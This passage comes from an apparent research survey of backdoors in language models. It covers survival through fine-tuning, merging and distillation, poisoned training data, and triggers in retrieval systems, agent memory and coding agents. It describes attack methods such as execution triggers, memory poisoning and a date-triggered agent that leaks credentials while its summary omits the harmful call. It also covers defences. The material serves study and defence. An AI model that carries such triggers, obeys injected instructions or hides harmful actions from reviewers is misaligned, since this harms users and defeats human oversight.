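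A backdoor that partly survives fine-tuning can be hard to notice. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a service gives it. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean copy, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

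Developers also merge models, which combines the skills of several without further training. The simplest merge is a weighted average of the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}$$

People who merge models download them from public platforms, and *Merge Hijacking* (2025) warns that the merged model may inherit a backdoor from one of them. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *BadJudge* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that grade other models' answers, treats merging as a defence and cites earlier work in which an equal mix ($\alpha = 0.5$) diluted the backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), however, lists several attacks that survived merging, first in image classifiers and then in language models that classify text. It also describes an attack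 in which several models, each harmless alone, form a backdoored model when merged, though the attacker had to control all of them. Merging, like fine-tuning, may weaken ordinary backdoors but leave in place those designed to survive it.

None of this contradicts the survey. Averaging weights number by number makes sense only if both models have the same layout. A fine-tuned Llama model keeps the layout of the model it was tuned from, so a backdoored one can be merged this way with other versions of that model, but not with a Qwen model.

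### Reused data

Poisoned data has no such limit, because the same dataset can go into models of any family. Developers fine-tune on public instruction sets, text from paid workers and conversations with users. A backdoor in that data can reach a new model even if its developer never uses a backdoored one. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data, so the same few examples could affect models trained on very different amounts of text.

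In September 2026, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues tested reuse directly in *Pick Your Poison*. They planted three backdoors in Llama 3 8B. One made it refuse harmless requests, one made it print a destructive computer command, and one made it agree to harmful requests. Even when they fixed the trigger, the behaviour and the number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples they used.

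They then took ten sets of examples chosen for Llama 3 8B and ten random sets, and used each set unchanged to fine-tune nine other models. Five were Llama models, from Llama 2 to Llama 3.2, and the others were Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 4B and Yi 1.5 9B. For each model, they compared the best chosen set with the best random set.

| Backdoor | Llama models on which the best chosen set won | Models from other families on which it won | Total |
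|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 9 |
| Printing a destructive command | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 9 |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 9 |

The chosen sets won 16 of 27 comparisons. They would have won 13 or 14 on average if choosing them for Llama 3 8B had given no advantage on other models, so the advantage was slight at best. They won about as often on other Llama models (9 of 15) as on models outside the family (7 of 12). Some wins were tiny, such as the one for the refusal backdoor on Gemma, where the scores were 0.590 and 0.591.

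These scores are losses, so a lower score means a stronger backdoor. An average loss of $L$ per token means that, after the trigger, the model typically gives each token of the attacker's output a probability of $e^{-L}$. For the refusal backdoor, the best chosen set of poisoned examples gave a loss of 0.260 on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the source model, or about 77% per token. The loss was 0.220 on Mistral, or about 80%, and 2.007 on Llama 2 7B, or about 13%. The backdoor was therefore at least as strong in Mistral, which comes from another company, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and far stronger than in the older Llama 2 7B.

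The backdoor can work even when random sets beat chosen ones, because random sets contain poisoned examples too. For the destructive command, the best random set reached a loss of 0.006 on Mistral, a probability of more than 99% per token, while the best chosen set only got down to 0.438. The benefit of choosing examples on Llama did not transfer to Mistral in that case.

Muhamed and colleagues also checked whether the same random sets tended to work best on different models. Results correlated more closely for some pairs from different families, such as Mistral and Qwen3, than for some pairs within Llama, such as Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1. The comparison used only ten sets, so each correlation is a rough estimate, and the pattern varied between backdoors. Still, a developer can't assume that poison tested on a Llama model is harmless to a model from another family.

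These results and the survey can both be right. Mistral learned the attacker's rule from the poisoned examples, not from the Llama model, and stored it in its own way in its weights. Differences in internal representation hinder a backdoor that has to move between models, but they matter much less when each model learns the rule separately. Hu and colleagues describe an attack that poisons once and works on many models as an unsolved problem. For simple backdoors, poisoned data comes close to such an attack, provided that each developer trains on it. Hu and colleagues also base their statement about model families on general reasons rather than a measured transfer rate.

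### Why distillation usually loses the trigger

In distillation, the student's developer normally chooses the prompts. If none contains the trigger, a backdoored teacher answers them all normally, and the student's training data contains no examples of the bad behaviour.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether backdoors pass from teacher to student through distillation, using six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models answer harmful requests. Each teacher was distilled into a clean Llama 2 7B chat model with a popular public set of instructions, and the students were tested on 300 harmful prompts. With the trigger present, the teachers answered 10.3% to 93.3% of the prompts and the students 0.7% to 5.7%. The trigger raised a student's rate of harmful answers by at most three percentage points. Trigger words appeared in about 1% of the instructions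 or fewer, because attackers choose rare words to avoid setting off the backdoor by accident.

Several of these teachers had weak backdoors, which makes their students' low scores less informative. The clearest case of a backdoor failing to transfer is a model released by Rando and Tramèr, whose backdoor worked on 93.3% of prompts, compared with 2.0% in its student.

De Muri and colleagues then built two versions of a backdoor intended to survive distillation. One made the model answer harmful requests, and the other made it reply in French. In the tests below, the attacker knew which dataset the student's developer would use.

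| Teacher and student | Harmful answers by the student, with trigger | Harmful answers, no trigger | French answers by the student, with trigger | French answers, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French backdoor clearly passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, an exception to the survey's rule. The trigger raised Mistral's share of French answers by 65 points, slightly more than within Llama 2. The harmful backdoor did not pass to Mistral, which gave harmful answers about as often without the trigger as with it. The student's safeguards were weak, but the backdoored teacher may not have caused all of that weakness. In tests on Llama 3, students of clean teachers still gave harmful answers to about 10% of prompts,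 and to about 20% after distillation on mathematics. De Muri and colleagues describe their results as generalizing well across families, but only the French version supports this for Mistral. The Qwen student also had a high rate without a trigger, so the trigger accounts for only 18 of its 63 points.

### Text and probabilities

Whether a backdoor passes to the student also depends on how the student learns. It can imitate the teacher's text, as Vicuna did with ChatGPT's answers, or it can learn to match the probability the teacher gave to each possible next token, as the student models in De Muri and colleagues' experiments did. The probabilities contain much more information than the text, including how likely the teacher was to write something it did not write. Learning from them requires access to them and a way to match the two models' vocabularies, which is easiest within a model family.

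*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two methods. The teachers, a Qwen3 model and a Gemma model, refused at least 98.5% of requests that contained the trigger. Each teacher had a student of its own size and a smaller one from the same family. No training prompts were included to demonstrate the backdoor.

Students trained on the teacher's text refused an average of 1.72% of requests with the trigger, slightly less than the 2.19% for the same models before distillation. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused an average of 20.47%, and the larger Gemma student had the highest rate, at 85.5%. It refused only 4% of the same requests without the trigger, so it had learned to refuse mainly when the trigger was present. Its trigger followed the design of De Muri and colleagues, but three ordinary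 triggers also caused students of the same size to refuse 41.5% to 46% of requests.

Those last figures are much higher than De Muri and colleagues found for ordinary backdoors, even though their students also matched probabilities. Part of the reason may be that a chat model can already refuse requests, while a student has to overcome its safety training to give harmful answers. Most of the earlier teachers also had weaker backdoors. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their tests only once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

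The same methods passed on knowledge more easily than backdoors. Mansurov and colleagues trained a Qwen3 teacher on a set of science questions, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a small student on those numbers. The student's score on new questions rose from 50.0% to 56.3%, but fell to 47.4% when the numbers came from a clean teacher instead. They think knowledge passes more easily because it slightly changes what a teacher writes on many subjects, while a backdoor leaves the teacher's writing almost unchanged until the trigger appears.

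### When the training prompts contain the trigger

An attacker may also get the trigger into the prompts used for distillation. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) added a trigger to 150 of 3,000 training prompts and distilled backdoored Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers into smaller students of the same families. When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, students in all three families refused at least 95% of requests.

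The researchers then trained the same small models without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the planted refusal for the others. The Llama and Gemma models still refused 87% to 93% of requests with the trigger. The apparent inheritance therefore came mostly from reused data, since 150 examples were enough to create the backdoor again. Only the Qwen student, the smallest at 0.5 billion parameters, needed the teacher. It refused about 10% of these requests without a teacher, 62% after training on the teacher's text, and 95% after also training to match the teacher's probabilities. Text can therefore help pass on a backdoor when the prompts include the trigger, although it did not pass one on in the tests by Mansurov and colleagues.

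The students did not simply copy their teachers' rules. Sumit and colleagues also tried six meaningless strings of the same length as the trigger and calculated each model's selectivity:

$$S = \text{refusal rate with the trigger} - \text{average refusal rate with the six other strings}$$

The Llama students had a more precise backdoor than their teachers. The teachers refused 100% of requests with the real trigger and 70.6% of those with the wrong strings, a selectivity of 0.294. The students refused 96.9% and 5.8%, a selectivity of about 0.91. Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in the prompt, but their students responded only when it was at the end, as it had been in their training data. Someone who tests a student by putting the teacher's trigger elsewhere in the prompt could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

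### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model can sometimes pick up a trait from a teacher model's output, even when that output seems unrelated to the trait. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on them. The student came to prefer owls too when it shared the teacher's base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

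Cloud and colleagues explained it by the shared starting point. In a simplified version of the argument, both models begin with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training adds a small change $\Delta$. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how the outputs respond to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\delta = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

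$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

It can't be negative, whatever the input, so even training on numbers tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because $\Delta$ no longer describes the difference between the two models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related account, in which the student learns a direction in the model's activations that produces the trait. Directions taken from one model fitted that model's own text more reliably than other models' text.

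Later tests showed that a shared starting point helps greatly but isn't necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student named it in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

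Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted a run as a clear success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student of an unbiased teacher did. Between copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of runs passed this test, and the median rise in the animal's probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia models with different starting weights and a different order of data, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. When students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities, transfer was more consistent and took less training, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities included the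 names of animals, so the trait was less well hidden. Removing the names greatly reduced transfer in the cases the researchers tested.

Unlike a preference for cats, which is always active, a backdoor produces its behaviour only under a certain condition. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that training on number sequences can transmit this condition too. They trained Qwen teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained three students from the same base model on the teachers' number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names (ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%), compared with 95.5% for the teachers. On other prompts, the students' average was 0.0%.

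Those students matched the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 sequences. A student trained only on the numbers themselves needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues used only 3,000 sequences, which may be why their students did not learn a backdoor from the text of the numbers.

Dubiński and colleagues tested transfer between model families using a skill, counting letters, rather than the backdoor. Training a Qwen student on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a modified setup. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. The Nemotron student could learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

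## 2024 to 2026: Triggers in retrieval systems, customised assistants and coding agents

Most people use a language model inside an application, such as a customer-service assistant or a program that edits code. The application adds text to what the user types and often lets the model take actions. The added text gives attackers more places to put a trigger, some of which don't require access to the model's weights. When the model can take actions, a trigger can cause it to do something harmful, such as send a file to a stranger, as well as give a bad answer.

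### What an application adds to a model

The builder of an application usually writes a system prompt and may also attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a particular task. Many applications retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, and some keep a memory of earlier sessions. An agent also has tools that let it send messages, change files or run commands. Each part has its own suppliers, any of whom could be dishonest or hacked.

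| Part of the application | Who could tamper with it | What a trigger could set off |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Whoever wrote or supplied the assistant | A hidden rule for certain inputs |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit a page, file or message that the application reads | The attacker's instructions instead of the user's |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent stores | Retrieval of a harmful example during a later task |
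| Adapter or downloaded model | Its publisher, or whoever supplied its training data | Behaviour trained into the weights |
| Tools and add-ons | Their developers, or someone who takes over a developer's account | A harmful action, if the tool's output contains the trigger |

Wei and colleagues, who used writing styles as triggers, describe how such an attack could work in an office. A company builds an email assistant on a downloaded model. The model's publisher has hidden a backdoor in an adapter, or in a system prompt stored in the model's configuration, where the company doesn't see it. An outsider then sends an email written in the trigger style, and the assistant adds the attacker's text, such as a link, to its summary. The employee who reads the summary has typed nothing unusual and may never open the original email.

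*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that one malicious entry in a shared plugin registry could reach every agent that installs community plugins automatically. Software installers often check that a file is identical to the one its publisher released. That check doesn't help here, because the file is genuine and the harm comes from what its text leads the agent to do.

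### Strings that turn documents into commands

A model receives its instructions and the documents it must work on as one stretch of text with no fixed boundary between them, so it has to infer from context which parts are commands. In attacks that exploit this weakness, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, distinguish the payload, which is the instruction the attacker wants the model to follow, from the execution trigger, which is the text around it that makes the model treat it as an instruction. People had written execution triggers by hand, usually telling the model to ignore what came before. Pasquini and colleagues searched for them automatically, as earlier researchers had done for jailbreak strings.

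They define an ideal execution trigger $T$ by the condition

$$G(\Sigma(T(\alpha))) \equiv G(\alpha) \quad \text{for every payload } \alpha \text{ and every prompt } \Sigma$$

Here $G$ is the model's answer and $\Sigma$ is the application's prompt, including the document in which the attacker has hidden the payload. The condition means that the model responds as if the payload were its entire input. No real trigger achieves this for every payload and prompt, but the best ones succeeded about 95% of the time on Llama 3. In targeted attacks, the new triggers were three to six times as effective as existing handwritten ones.

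Applications that retrieve documents are harder to attack, because the string has to reach the model first. The application cuts each document into pieces, and a second model, the embedding model, turns each piece into a list of numbers. When a user asks a question, the application converts the question in the same way and selects the pieces closest to it, often by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{c}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{c}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert}$$

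where $\mathbf{q}$ represents the question and $\mathbf{c}$ a piece of a document. An attack fails if the cut separates the trigger from its payload, or if the piece that contains them isn't similar enough to the question. Pasquini and colleagues showed that an attacker can search for triggers that survive both steps.

In their main tests, the attacker had the target model's weights but did not know the user's task or the wording of the application's prompt. Transfer to other models was limited by default, so the 95% is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on an application that runs on a closed model. Likewise, in the 2026 test by Hofer and colleagues, strings made on a small Qwen model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude.

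### Poisoned memory and hidden instructions

*AgentPoison* (2024), by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, attacks the retrieval step without changing the language model's weights. The attacker adds a few harmful examples to an agent's memory or document collection, then searches for a trigger that makes the embedding model place requests that contain it close to those examples and far from everything else. The application then retrieves the harmful examples, and the agent imitates them. Requests without the trigger retrieve ordinary entries.

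Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that handles health records. They report that it succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, and that normal performance fell by less than 1%. The triggers also transferred to embedding models other than the one used to find them, which is different from transferring between the chat models that write the answers. Replacing the chat model with a safer one would leave the poisoned entries in the agent's memory.

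Two other attacks from 2024 put the hidden rule in the prompt. Rui Zhang and colleagues studied customised assistants, which people make by writing instructions for an existing model and share with others. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, a dishonest builder adds a hidden rule telling the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain word, has a certain sentence structure or concerns a certain topic. The researchers tested this on text classification with three closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3) and three open-weight ones, and found that it worked without spoiling the assistants' normal performance.

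*BadChain* (2024), by Zhen Xiang and colleagues, teaches a model to respond to a trigger through worked examples instead of an explicit rule. Users often get better answers to difficult questions by showing a model a few solved problems, with the reasoning written out. In the attack, some of those solutions contain the trigger and an extra reasoning step that leads to a wrong answer. The model then adds the same step when a new question contains the trigger. The attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on GPT-4, averaged over six sets of tasks. The researchers also tried it on GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and found that models with stronger reasoning were generally more susceptible.

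This reverses the pattern for adversarial strings, which often failed on the strongest models. A hidden rule or a set of examples relies on the ability to follow instructions and learn from context, which every good model has, so the attack can move between model families with little or no adjustment. It is also easier to expose, because the rule is in readable text. Application developers can look for it in prompts they get from others, though users of a finished assistant usually can't see the prompt.

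### Agents with a backdoor in their weights

Reading the prompt doesn't help detect a backdoor in the model's weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reviews several such attacks on agents. The earliest it describes, BadAgent from 2024, poisoned the data used to fine-tune an agent, so that a chosen string led to harmful tool calls. The string could be in the user's request or in something the agent came across while working, such as a web page. If the agent comes across the string this way, the attacker needs no contact with the user.

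Developers often train agents on traces, which are records of another agent working through tasks step by step. According to ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, poisoning 2% of the traces made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. The researchers tested one agent that used tools and another that browsed the web. Extensive fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor.

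The trigger in *SilentCall* (2026) is the date. The agent works correctly until the computer's clock reaches a chosen year. It then sends the user's credentials (passwords or access keys) to the attacker while it carries out the requested task, and its reply mentions only the task. *Model-as-a-Trojan* gives a success rate of at least 99.6% on triggered requests. Nobody has to deliver such a trigger. A company that tests the agent before the chosen year will see only normal behaviour unless it sets the clock forward to that year.

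An attacker can publish a backdoored model that runs inside programs people already use. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tests backdoored models with 4 and 9 billion parameters inside Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that connect a model to a programmer's files and commands. Its emit rate is the share of triggered runs in which the model writes the harmful command. The paper measures separately whether the command works. A model may respond to the trigger but get a detail of the command wrong, so that the attack fails.

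Microsoft published two warnings about such agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a more direct method, where editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent.

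### A harmful command planted in pretraining

All these attackers supply the finished model or the data for its last stage of training. An attacker who can only post text on the internet has less control. Souly and colleagues had planted backdoors during pretraining, but only harmless ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the October 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, tested whether poisoned web text could make a finished agent produce a dangerous command. The command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the harm can change after the model is trained.

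Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that works through a computer's command line. Over three stages, the model imitated good answers, learned from preferences between answers, and practised on tasks that a program could check.

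They used two triggers. The first was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The second was any file path containing the company name "Anthropic", which a user's own request might include. The table gives the results after all training, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 tries.

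| Model size | File path in the user's request | Rare string in added text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% does not mean that the largest model wrote the command nearly every time it met the trigger. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of producing the command on each try, then

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32} = 0.927 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 0.08$$

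The average chance per try is therefore at least about 8%, and it could be much higher if some prompts produced the command almost every time. Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that an agent in real use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a company that runs thousands of agents, but a single user who mentions such a path once faces a smaller risk than the table suggests.

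Clean models never wrote the command. On prompts without the trigger, poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries. At that rate, as many as 1.9% of prompts could produce the command at least once in 32 tries, which is far below 92.7% but close to the 2.1% for the rare string on the smallest model. The poison didn't harm ordinary performance. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for the clean one.

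The backdoor's success rate was low straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and replies. Once clean training had taught them the format, the largest model's rate for the file path trigger was 92.0%, and it was 91.3% and 92.7% after the next two stages. The model had also learned a general pattern, since the test used paths that were not in the poisoned documents and the rate was almost the same for paths that were.

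The results in the table came from documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose. Sample conversations that showed an agent obeying the rule were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% for the file path on the largest model and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct what the model has learned as fact. The prose documents are also harder for defenders to filter out of web data than conversations containing an odd command.

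The success rate of about 92% and the poisoning rate of 0.0005% appear in the same sentence of the abstract, but they come from different tests. The researchers tested the lower poisoning rates with only the rare string, on the largest model, and with one training run per rate. The agent wrote the command on 0.8% of prompts when 0.01% of the data was poisoned, and on 1.4%, or around 14 of about 1,000 test prompts, when 0.0005% was. Results also vary widely between runs by chance. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the run used for this comparison scored 20.0%, while three such runs averaged 10.5%. The results show that a trace of the backdoor can survive at very low poisoning rates, but give little idea of how strong it would usually be.

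Even so, it allows a rough comparison with the harmless behaviours tested earlier. The 0.0005% consisted of 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 longer documents, about 420,000 tokens, to plant a backdoor that reliably made models output gibberish. Similar amounts of poisoned text therefore produced a reliable backdoor in one study and a barely detectable one in the other, likely in part because Hu and colleagues tested a harder behaviour and their models went through later training. Their work points to a more serious kind of threat from pretraining data, but it does not show that a few hundred documents could take over a coding agent.

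The effect of model size is also uncertain beyond 4 billion parameters. Success rose with size in every configuration, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. But all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas developers train their largest models on far more text, so the experiment didn't test what happens when model size and training data grow together. It also used only one command. A backdoor that wrote a different, subtle flaw into each program would be harder to notice, and nobody knows whether it would survive clean training as well as a fixed command does.

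### Limiting what an agent can do

Hu and colleagues consider controls on an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data. These controls only have to recognise the harmful action, and they work the same way whether it was caused by a planted trigger, a found one or a mistake by the model. An input filter would have to recognise the trigger itself, which may be an ordinary file path that the agent needs for its work.

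They recommend several such controls:

- isolation, or sandboxing, which runs the agent in a closed environment, so that a command can damage only what is inside, and cannot download anything if the environment has no internet connection;
- least privilege, which gives the agent only the files, passwords and tools that its task requires;
- lists of permitted operations, or a person's approval for risky ones;
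- classifiers that examine each action before the computer carries it out.

Even an imperfect check can help a lot. Suppose that an agent has an 8% chance of writing a harmful command each time it meets a trigger, and that a reviewer misses one such command in 20. Without the reviewer, the chance of at least one harmful command running in 32 encounters is about 93%. With the reviewer, it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.08 \times 0.05)^{32} \approx 12\%$$

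The calculation assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert, but *SilentCall* describes how attention tends to lapse. Users check each action at first, but after a run of correct results they approve actions automatically and read only the agent's summary, which in this attack omits the harmful call. Asking for approval only when an action is risky gives people less to review, and showing them the actual command rather than the agent's description removes one way to deceive them. Automatic monitoring does not rely on human attention, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* reports that monitoring tool calls as they happen can catch the SilentCall attack.

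Permission limits are much less useful when the harmful action looks like the agent's normal work. The email assistant in Wei and colleagues' example has to be allowed to write summaries, and the attacker's link is more text in a summary. An agent that needs customer records and email to do its job can leak the records by email. A coding agent has to be allowed to write code, so it can also write bad code. Here somebody has to check the content of the work, though tight permissions still limit how much an attacker can reach.

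### Cases outside the laboratory

Reports of attacks on AI tools often use the words "poisoned" and "backdoor" for ordinary malicious software. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates harmful code hidden in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for, from behaviour trained into the weights. Three incidents from 2026 involved malicious software that reached people through AI tools:

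- In June, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a worm called Miasma struck Microsoft's projects on the code-sharing site GitHub after a developer opened an infected folder, and 73 of them were disabled within 105 seconds. The worm could start when a programmer opened a project in tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI.
- Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an extension that used the name of Anthropic's coding tool. Its "backdoor" was a lasting means of remote access to the victim's computer.
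- In November, as reported by Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained code that stole access credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub. It ran whenever the programming language Python started.

These attacks show that attackers already target the channels that would distribute a backdoored model or adapter, and that developers install such components without close inspection. None of the attacks needed a model with a hidden rule in its weights.

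The clear examples of planted triggers in models that anyone can download come from researchers who disclosed them, such as the Gaperon team and Rando and Tramèr. A harder case is a model that behaves differently under some condition when nobody is known to have planted the difference. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive there. In one test, the share of answers with serious flaws rose from 19% to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet.

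The mention of Tibet meets the definition of a trigger, but it is a weak one. It added about eight percentage points to a rate that was already high, while a useful backdoor would have a false trigger rate near zero. CrowdStrike suggested that the effect could be an unintended result of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, which may have linked such subjects with negative behaviour in general. It did not accuse DeepSeek of training the model to write insecure code. Outsiders can measure the difference in the code, but they can't establish its cause without DeepSeek's training data.

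## 2023 to 2026: Defences against trigger strings in the input

Limits on an agent's tools reduce the harm from a trigger that has already worked, while other defences try to stop the trigger from working. Since 2023, researchers have tried filtering out strange prompts, altering prompts before the model reads them, retraining the model, and checking its answers. Many published defences did much worse against attackers who adapted to them, so a low success rate for existing trigger strings is weak evidence that a defence will keep working.

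### Perplexity filters

The strings from the 2023 search look like gibberish, which gave defenders something to detect. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity, the measure of unpredictability that Souly and colleagues later used to recognise gibberish in a model's output. For a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

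$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Ordinary sentences follow patterns that a language model has learned, so it gives most of their tokens a fairly high probability. It gives nearly every token in a nonsense string a low one. If each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the string's perplexity is 10,000.

A filter that measures perplexity over a whole prompt can miss a short nonsense string. If a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/20 each and 20 nonsense tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each, its perplexity is only about 69. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a version that measures perplexity over ten tokens at a time and blocks the prompt if any stretch is too unpredictable.

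The filters were tested on five open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, using attack strings made on Vicuna and Guanaco. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the others. The ten-token version missed none.

The filters also flagged ordinary prompts. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the ten-token version 8.9%, with a high of 16% on Guanaco. Attacks are rare, so nearly all the prompts such a filter blocks would be harmless. If one prompt in 10,000 contains an attack string, the whole-prompt filter would block about 100 attacks and 63,000 harmless prompts in every million. Jain and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts for further checks instead of rejecting them.

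Harmless prompts can also be unpredictable. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a GPT-2 perplexity of about 137, and doubling the final "d" raises it to about 1,045. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can also cause false alarms. Its perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against attacks in readable language. Perplexity filtering adds little computation, because a model calculates the required probabilities anyway.

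The perplexity filter has become less effective on its own. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that it separated existing adversarial strings perfectly from natural prompts but failed once attackers adapted. The strings in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for strings from the 2023 search.

### Rewording the prompt and taking a vote

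Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the model. The paraphrase usually left out the string. On Vicuna, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no string. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without a string. On Alpaca it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of the harmful requests even without the string. Paraphrasing can only restore refusals that the string had prevented. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco.

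In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of an adversarial string's characters could bring its success rate below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes a few random characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge then decides which answers comply with a harmful request. If more than half do, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the answers that don't comply.

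Suppose there are five copies, and the attack still works on each with a probability of 0.2. The defence fails if the attack works on at least three:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 5.8\%$$

With 11 copies, the attack's success rate falls to about 1.2%. The vote only helps if the attack fails on most copies. If the attack had a 0.6 probability of succeeding on each copy, voting over five copies would raise its success rate to 68%.

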